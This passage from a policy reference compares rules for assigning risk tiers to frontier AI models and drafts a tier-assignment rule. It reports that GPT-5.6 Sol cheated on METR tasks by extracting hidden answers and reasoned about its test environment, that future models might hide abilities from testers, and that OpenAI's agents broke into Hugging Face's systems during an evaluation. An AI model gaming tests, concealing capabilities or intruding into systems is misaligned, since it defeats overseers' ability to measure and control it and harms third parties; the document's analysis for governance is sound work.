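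The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of them, it asked about security and independent evaluations of models. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Implementing rules published on EUR-Lex also provide for independent experts to take part. Such an evaluation would be the nearest equivalent to a DIBCAC assessment, because the provider would not choose the assessor.

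### State laws that sort developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains or starts to train such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

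New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law more closely, and it uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

The table applies the formula above to three imaginary models.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the states' 10²⁶? |
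|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 300 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

If two companies each train one of the largest of these models, and one has revenue of $600 million while the other has $50 million, California requires only the richer company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test spares start-ups a good deal of paperwork, but the two models could do the same damage in the hands of a thief or a terrorist. Under CMMC, a five-person machine shop with a restricted drawing needs the same level as a large manufacturer with the same drawing.

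SB 53 leaves the ranking of models to the developer. A large frontier developer has to explain in its framework how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the law allows these thresholds to have several tiers. It also has to describe how it uses outside assessors. No state official approves the thresholds or decides whether a model has reached one.

The law lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or does not follow its own framework. The False Claims Act supports self-assessment under CMMC in a similar way. But the California penalty is a much weaker deterrent than the EU's, where a company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million.

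The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. The legislature has to pass them.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ranks the dangerous capabilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber security.

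A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its finding on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

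The experts' assessments match the written threshold more closely. Astra found unknown flaws in a protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a protected operating system to take full control. OpenAI still had to decide whether success against one browser and one operating system amounted to "many" systems. Agencies make the same kind of judgement under FIPS 199 when they decide whether harm is "serious".

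On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It confirmed the level 25 days later and released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The early warning was sensible because it let OpenAI tighten its controls before it had finished testing.

The Critical level requires stronger safeguards during a model's development and before its release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In a test built from attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

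Some of the safeguards check for harmful actions that no user asked for. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cyber security.

OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but that delay did not result from the Critical level. The pause followed a cyber evaluation during which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

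OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, declared the result and judged the safeguards good enough for release. A defence contractor that assesses itself has less freedom, because the government writes its requirements and chooses its level. OpenAI reported that outsiders had tried to defeat its safeguards, but its announcement did not name any outside body that confirmed the level. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

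OpenAI accepted delays and restrictions on its own product, which is some evidence that it applied the framework honestly. But the declaration also benefited OpenAI by advertising to customers that Astra was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. A model that falls just short of a threshold is a harder test of a company's honesty, because the company has no new safeguards to announce and outsiders have less reason to look closely.

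### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not at CB-2 in its system card, the report on testing that it published with the model. CB-1 concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological (CB) weapons. CB-2 concerns help with new weapons that could do far more damage than known ones.

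A model at CB-1 needs safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers, and strong protection against theft of its weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy. Anthropic introduced protections of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the CB-1 finding probably changed little. The CB-2 finding mattered more because it meant Anthropic did not have to meet the stricter expectations for that threshold.

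Anthropic made both findings itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the equivalent of OpenAI's framework, provides for outside experts to review some of its risk reports, but those experts cannot impose a different finding. No US law required a government official to approve either finding.

The two companies' labels are also hard to compare. "Critical" describes what Astra can do in cyber security, while CB-1 describes what Opus 5.5 can do with chemical and biological weapons, so a customer cannot tell from the labels which model is more dangerous overall. FIPS 199 at least gives every agency the same three ratings and definitions.

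### Federal agencies and "high-impact" uses

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for agencies' own use of AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The agency decides this separately for each use. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

Suppose the parks agency uses one AI model to draft trail notices and to decide which rescue requests its rangers answer first. Only the rescue decisions are high-impact. The agency has to test the model before using it for rescues, assess its likely effects, monitor it and have a trained person oversee it. A much less capable model would need the same precautions if it did the same job.

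OMB lists some uses that agencies should presume are high-impact, such as controlling parts of the power grid. An agency can decide that a particular use on the list does not meet the definition, but it must record its reasons. Its chief AI officer can also waive a specific precaution in writing and must report the waiver to OMB. This process is closer to FedRAMP than to CMMC, because the agency that wants the product also judges the risk of using it.

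Even if an agency carefully assessed how it would use a model and bought it through a FedRAMP-certified service, nobody in government would have ranked what an attacker could do with that model.

### A defence framework built on CMMC

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must add the framework to the defence purchasing rules and to CMMC. The framework would apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

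According to ARI, an advocacy group that campaigned for the section, the framework must cover theft, tampering, supply chains and risks from a company's own staff. It must also account for the risk that security measures will slow progress. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the department must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits.

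These rules would protect AI models from theft and sabotage. They would not necessarily rank models by how much harm they could do, although a more dangerous model would justify tighter security. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that helps customers write malicious software.

In January 2026, Crowell & Moring described the framework as still to come. With the July suspension in place, AI companies would assess their own security if the department added the framework to CMMC.

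Section 1533 of the act could lead to something closer to a tier for models. It creates a team to set mandatory assessment and oversight requirements for AI models that the department uses, according to ARI's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*. The requirements would not cover other models.

### Voluntary testing by governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. Developers can give either organization access to a model before release, and its experts look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

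Neither body assigns a tier. They can tell a company that its model is better at cyber attacks than the company thought, but they cannot move the model from High to Critical or stop its release. Their assessments are still valuable because their staff do not depend on sales of the model. However, a developer that expects an unwelcome result can withhold access or give them too little time to test. Because the assessment is voluntary, the developer can still release its model after refusing, whereas a defence contractor that refuses a required assessment loses the contract.

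### The rules side by side

The first two rows show CMMC and FedRAMP for comparison. "Overrule" means changing the tier or finding itself, not punishing a company afterwards.

| Rule | What it sorts, and by what | When | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Contracts, by the information involved | Before the solicitation | The programme office | Senior defence officials |
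| FedRAMP | Cloud services, by the evidence that the provider supplies | When the provider applies | The provider chooses the class, and FedRAMP or a sponsoring agency reviews the evidence | FedRAMP can withdraw a certification |
| EU AI Act | Models, by training compute or capabilities | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it; designation can come at any time | The provider notifies; the Commission can designate | The Commission can reject a rebuttal, and EU courts can review its decisions |
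| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers, by training compute and revenue | From the start of training, with revenue measured over the previous year | The developer applies the definitions | State authorities and courts, if the developer misapplies them |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Models, by dangerous capabilities | During development and before release | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI's board |
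| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Models, by dangerous capabilities | Before release, and in later risk reports | Anthropic | Nobody outside the company |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies' uses of AI, by their effect on rights and safety | Before the agency relies on the AI | The agency | The agency's own leaders, with OMB overseeing waivers |
| Section 1513 of the defence act | AI that the department buys, by security risks | Once the department has written the framework | The Department of Defense | Congress |
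| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; they test models without assigning a tier | Often before release, if the developer agrees | Not applicable | Not applicable |

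## Drafting a tier-assignment rule for frontier AI models

CMMC fixes the level before anyone checks the contractor. It can do this because an official can usually judge how sensitive information is, such as a drawing of a fuel valve, without testing the network of the machine shop that will use it. People learn how dangerous a frontier AI model is largely by testing it, so a rule for AI cannot simply copy CMMC.

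Suppose a government copied this arrangement anyway, testing the most dangerous models itself and letting developers test the rest. A new model would have to be tested before it could be assigned a tier, but its tier would determine who should test it. In practice the developer would test it first because it has the model first, and its results would decide whether the government ever tested the model.

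The government can avoid the problem by assigning a tier twice. A provisional tier, based on facts available before testing, determines who tests the model and how thoroughly. The government then uses the test results to assign a confirmed tier, which determines how strictly the developer must control the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats training compute as an initial filter and bases high-stakes decisions on measures of capability and risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also describes using compute to select models for scrutiny and capability to sort them afterwards.

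### A label with a secret threshold

The US government already has a label for some AI models, "covered frontier model". Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The order's text in the Federal Register also requires the agencies to set the threshold at which a model gets the label. The government can then ask the developer for up to 30 days' access to the model before it is shared with other trusted partners.

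A developer can refuse the access but cannot refuse the label, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the government might not tell the developer about the assessment. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

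The government has good reason to hide its test questions, since a developer could train a model on the answers, but it has less reason to hide the whole threshold. A machine shop can look up which CUI categories require a higher level and prepare for it, while an AI developer has to guess where the threshold is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes.

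### Danger, checking and protection

Three published scales could help in drafting a better rule, but they measure different things. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts models into three tiers by their capability, their autonomy, their field of use, and their purpose and demonstrated safety. A model's highest result on any of these sets its tier, which determines who may access the model.

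*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), according to how thoroughly the auditors check a company. At AAL-1, a small outside team spends a few weeks on one system and accepts much of what the company says without verifying it. At AAL-2, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and confirm that they are examining the model the company has deployed. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would involve continuous monitoring and could catch most or all serious deception, but neither is feasible yet.

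The third scale ranks protection against theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises a report that the company's chief executive wrote with RAND, a research organisation. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a company could hold off. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker described SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against organised criminals or insiders, and SL5 as protection for a target that a state has made a priority.

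A rule should keep these scales separate, as CMMC does when it gives two kinds of assessor the same 110 requirements, because a model's danger doesn't determine how well it is tested or guarded. The published scales for checking and protection leave open which models need which level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front, but go no further. RAND describes a later version of its framework, which covers protecting the secrets of how companies build models, as "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive". A danger tier can determine which level of checking and protection each model needs.

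### The draft rule

The rule below is this reference's own construction, and no government has adopted it. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. A developer notifies a public body before it trains or releases a model if the developer spends more than a set amount on AI each year, or if the model's training will take more than 10²⁵ operations.
2. The developer proposes a provisional rating from 1 to 3 for each of three hazards: biology, cyber and autonomy. The public body accepts or changes the ratings within 14 days.
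3. The highest provisional rating becomes the provisional tier. Developers test Tier 1 models themselves, accredited outside evaluators test Tier 2 models, and government testers take Tier 3.
4. The testers switch off the model's safeguards and measure each hazard, using a scoring method that the public body fixed in advance. They base each rating on the upper end of the range of likely results.
5. The public body assigns the confirmed tier, which is the highest of the three measured ratings, and publishes its reasons without details that would help an attacker. If the results point to a higher tier than the provisional one, the testers for that tier repeat the work first.
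6. The confirmed tier sets the minimum controls on release and the minimum protection for the model's weights.
7. An agency that deploys the model may raise the tier for its own use, but may not lower it.
8. Until the body confirms a tier, the provisional tier's controls apply. If the body misses its deadline, the developer may release the model under those controls.
9. Certain events, listed further below, reopen the tier.

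The public body would write a model's category in the manner of FIPS 199:

model category = {(biology, 2), (cyber, 3), (autonomy, 1)}

This model would be in Tier 3. The table suggests what the ratings could mean.

| Rating | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds little to what people can find in public sources | Adds little to existing hacking tools | Completes half of software tasks that take a skilled person up to 16 hours |
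| 2 | Significantly helps people with basic training make known weapons | Carries out much of an attack on an ordinary target | The same, for tasks of more than 16 and up to 160 hours |
| 3 | Significantly helps experts make new weapons that could do far more damage | Breaks into many well-protected targets without human help | The same, for tasks of more than 160 hours |

The ratings are numbers because the FIPS 199 levels of low, moderate and high would not separate the models. FIPS 199 rates any potential loss of life as high, and a model that helps with even a known biological weapon could lead to many deaths. Many frontier models would therefore be rated high, and officials would have little basis for choosing which to examine first.

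As in a cloud system, the high-water mark can hide which hazard matters. Officials should therefore publish all three ratings and choose controls by hazard where they can. A model rated 3 only for biology needs strong filters on biological questions, but there is little reason to stop it from writing software.

### Setting the provisional tier

For each hazard, the developer would calculate:

provisional rating = min(3, max(predecessor's rating, compute floor) + access adjustment)

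The compute floor is 1 for a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations and 2 for a model trained with more. The access adjustment is 1 if the developer plans to publish the weights and 0 otherwise. A developer with no earlier model uses 2 in place of a predecessor's rating.

Suppose a developer's last model was rated 2 for biology, 2 for cyber and 1 for autonomy, and its next one will take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the developer offers the new model only through its own website, the provisional category is 2 in all three areas, and outside evaluators test the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, every rating rises to 3 and government testers replace the outside evaluators.

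Open models warrant the extra care because the developer cannot take back published weights. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The adjustment no longer applies after testing, so an open model that scores 1 on every hazard is placed in Tier 1 like any other model with those scores.

Evaluators already rely on earlier models' results. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from its finding that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks. It judged the new model to be a small improvement partly because it found "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". A developer that has made a risk-critical change of this kind should not be able to rely on the earlier model's low rating,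 and the public body could raise the provisional rating by one level.

An obvious objection is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. They add that developers and officials could count the same model's training compute differently, since it is unclear, for example, whether to include failed runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

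*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand one, or let the finished model use much more computing power when it answers. The draft rule addresses the first three by defining "predecessor" to include any model that the new one builds on, as well as the developer's own most dangerous model. Testers can address the fourth by giving the model as much computing power as a serious attacker could afford.

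Compute therefore sets only a minimum rating in the formula, as Toh and Jain also recommend, and cannot lower a rating. It is still useful because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers instead of particular models, for example based on their annual spending on research or computing. The draft rule uses this approach for the duty to notify, so that the duty would cover a future model like o1-mini. It does not use spending to set the tier, because one company may sell both a small model for drafting emails and a large one that finds flaws in web browsers. But model tiers will miss some dangers that regulating the whole company could address, such as an employee who sabotages its safety systems.

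### Who assigns the tier

The developer knows the model best, so it should propose the ratings. It should not make the final decision, because a higher tier costs it money and takes more time. A defence contractor that could choose its own minimum CMMC level would have the same incentive to choose a low one.

Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign tiers. Developers can assign them quickly, but without independent verification. Regulators can put thresholds in law, which carries more authority but is slower and less precise. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body certifies each tier using published tests and the developer's evidence.

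The draft rule also uses a public body, but it should divide the work. One agency could write and publish the thresholds, a separate group could test the models, and a senior official could assign the tiers. This would answer the objection to the NSA's double role under the executive order, and it would resemble CMMC, in which different people write the requirements and assess contractors.

Lawfare describes an industry self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. It could help by drawing on developers' technical knowledge and updating tests faster than Congress can. Critics fear that the industry would control it, which is a good reason to have a public official assign the tier.

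An agency that uses the model has a narrower role. It could require more testing for its own use, but it could not lower the model's tier. If the parks agency used a Tier 1 model to rank rescue requests, it could demand the testing that Tier 2 models receive. Congress has already accepted a version of this approach for defence. According to ARI, Section 1533 of the defence act calls for assessment levels that reflect the risk of each use. But the parks agency could not move a Tier 3 model to Tier 1 on the grounds that it would use the model only for trail notices, because the model would be just as useful to someone who stole it.

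### Government testers for the top tier

Some reasons for using government assessors at CMMC Level 3 apply even more strongly to testing dangerous AI models. Testers need to know what a weapons programme or a foreign hacking group still finds difficult, and some of that knowledge is secret. Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Secret knowledge mainly helps a Level 3 assessor ask better questions, but someone testing a model for biological weapons risk may need it to recognise a dangerous answer.

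The argument about fees also applies here. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may start "rubber stamping". Solving this requires changing only how evaluators are paid. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and the public body could choose the evaluator, so even Tier 2 evaluators would not depend on a client's goodwill.

A tier-assignment rule for frontier AI would cover few companies but might require many assignments. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier, far fewer than the thousands of defence contractors with CUI. However, a developer may release several models in a year and update each many times, while a contractor's network may change little.

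Two other reasons do not apply well to frontier AI models. The Department of Defense wanted to spare contractors the cost of a second assessor, which hardly matters to a company that spends billions on training. The department also had a direct interest in protecting its own secrets. An AI model mostly puts the public at risk, and a government eager to stay ahead of other countries may want the model released quickly.

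Government testers are also scarce. CAISI, the American testing centre, is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about their independence.

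Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more. These audits cover more than a model's capabilities, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of capability tests. At that price, CAISSI's whole budget would pay for at most ten tests. If ten companies each released two Tier 3 models a year, the centre would need at least twice its present budget for those tests alone.

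More money would not immediately produce experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of specialised safety evaluation probably has a few hundred full-time employees, including more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute. The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and do not rely on developers' fees. Federal officials would still make the final decision. Using these centres is probably the quickest way to get enough testers for Tier 3, though they also have other government work.

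Outside evaluators would handle Tier 2, and they need more freedom to report their findings than they have now. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model before publication. METR (2026) wrote that the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information. Under the draft rule, an evaluator should send its findings directly to the public body, without needing the developer's permission.

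### One model and three possible ratings

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring method can matter. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

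Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, but it also calculated results with those attempts excluded or counted as successes.

The table applies the draft rule's illustrative limits of 16 hours (two working days) and 160 hours (four working weeks).

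| How METR treats cheating | Best estimate | Rating from the best estimate | Upper end of the 95% range | Rating from the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 1 | 40 hours | 2 |
| It discards the attempts | 71 hours | 2 | 11,400 hours | 3 |
| As success | Over 270 hours | 3 | Over 270 hours | 3 |

The same model could get any of the three autonomy ratings, depending on how the testers treat cheating. If its other ratings were both 1, the scoring method would determine whether the developer, an outside evaluator or the government had to carry out further tests. If its cyber rating was 3, the model would be in Tier 3 whatever its autonomy rating, but officials would not know how closely to watch it when it worked alone.

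Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging whether Sol can do a programmer's job, but less sense for judging what Sol might do without permission, because finding a hole in the test is itself a worrying skill. Counting it as success probably overstates how long a project Sol can complete, since extracting a hidden answer may be much easier than doing the task. Testers should record cheating as separate evidence about autonomy instead of combining everything into one number.

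It is safer to base a rating on the upper end of the range than on the best estimate. METR's usual method estimates Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40, so the true value could be above the 16-hour limit. Using the upper end raises the rating from 1 to 2. It also gives developers a reason to support more testing, because a larger set of good tasks would narrow the range and might bring the rating back down.

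### When caution goes too far

Assigning tiers by the upper end of the range could also put every new model in the top tier. If METR discards the attempts in which Sol cheated, the range extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. That figure reflects the missing data much more than Sol's ability. METR did not consider any of its estimates robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the general trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

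A false Tier 3 rating wastes the time of scarce government testers and may delay a useful model. It could also make officials take the tier less seriously, as happens when an office puts a CUI mark on every email. The draft rule therefore uses the upper end of the range from one scoring method chosen in advance, rather than the highest number any method can produce.

Sol would therefore get a rating of 2 if the public body had adopted METR's usual method. Because the alternative methods give such different results, the body could apply a rating of 3 for up to 60 days while testers repair the tasks and test again. If the new results were still unclear, the official would have to use judgement and explain the decision in writing. A formula would be simpler, but a bad measurement should not leave a model in the top tier indefinitely.

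Brundage and colleagues suggest another safeguard: letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. For example, a small email-writing model might inherit a cyber rating of 3 from its developer's most dangerous model. An official could exempt it if a short test showed that it had lost the relevant abilities.

### When a developer tests badly on purpose

A developer that wants to stay in Tier 1 might ask the model poor questions, give it too few tools or stop the test early. The low score could still look precise, because the usual statistical range does not account for a tester who never tried the best approach. An AAL-1 audit would not solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out.

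The provisional tier removes some of the temptation. A developer cannot move a model below it just by finding nothing, because the public body must also accept that the test was good enough. Toh and Jain similarly suggest putting a model one tier higher until its developer supplies the evidence.

For Tiers 1 and 2, government testers should also repeat a few tests each year on models they choose at random. If they found much higher capability than the developer reported, the developer would have to explain the difference and could lose the right to test its own models. Random checks would be useful even if every developer were honest, because outside testers may be better at getting a model to perform.

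The model may also behave differently during a test. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and future models might recognise a test well enough to hide an ability. No tier rule can fix that, but testers can make hiding an ability harder by using realistic tasks and comparing the results with records of what the model did inside the company.

### Protecting the weights

Tier 2 models could require SL3, and Tier 3 models SL4. Congress gave this approach some support in Section 1513 of the defence act. The text published by AGORA requires security in proportion to the risk from theft or tampering, and its strictest requirements offer protection similar to that of national security systems.

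SL5 would better suit a model that foreign intelligence services badly want to steal, but a rule could not require it immediately. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on work that companies must plan years in advance, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. The speaker at FAR.AI estimated that most frontier developers were only finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A company that expects to reach Tier 3 should therefore have to start planning for SL5 before it has a model that needs it.

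### Events that reopen a tier

A CMMC status can last three years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The public body should reopen a model's tier when:

- The developer trains the model further or makes another substantial change to it.
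- The developer gives it new tools, more freedom to act or much more computing power for each answer.
- The developer decides to publish the weights, or somebody steals them.
- The model causes or nearly causes serious harm.
- Someone finds a way to get much better results from it.
- Testers discover a fault in the test behind the present tier.
- Twelve months have passed since the last decision.

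The public body would not need to repeat every test. If the developer connects the model to a company's computer network, testers should reassess the cyber and autonomy ratings but can usually keep the biology rating. A review can also lower a tier, for example if software companies have fixed the kinds of flaw the model could exploit.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, has a similar provision. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require an NSA review before a covered model is first released and again before a substantially modified version is deployed. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30.

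The bill would allow release if the government missed its deadline. This would protect developers from officials who never decide, but it could reward a developer for submitting a complicated model when the testers are busiest. Under the draft rule, the developer could still release the model on time but would have to keep the provisional tier's controls, so it would have a reason to help the testers finish.

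### If the government suspends the rule

The department's suspension of outside assessments in July 2026 shows that a government can stop them while leaving the tiers in the regulation. Officials could do the same to an AI rule if testing became expensive or a rival country seemed to be catching up. Voluntary rules are no more durable. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that, within two years, all three leading developers weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises.

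The draft rule makes suspending testing less attractive. Defence contractors can now fall back on their own scores, but if a government stopped testing AI models, each new model would stay in its provisional tier and remain subject to that tier's controls. Developers that expected a lower confirmed tier would then want testing to resume.

A government could also suspend the controls. Congress could make this harder by putting the provisional tiers in a statute and requiring any suspension to have a published reason and an end date. A later Congress could repeal the statute, but it would have to do so in public.
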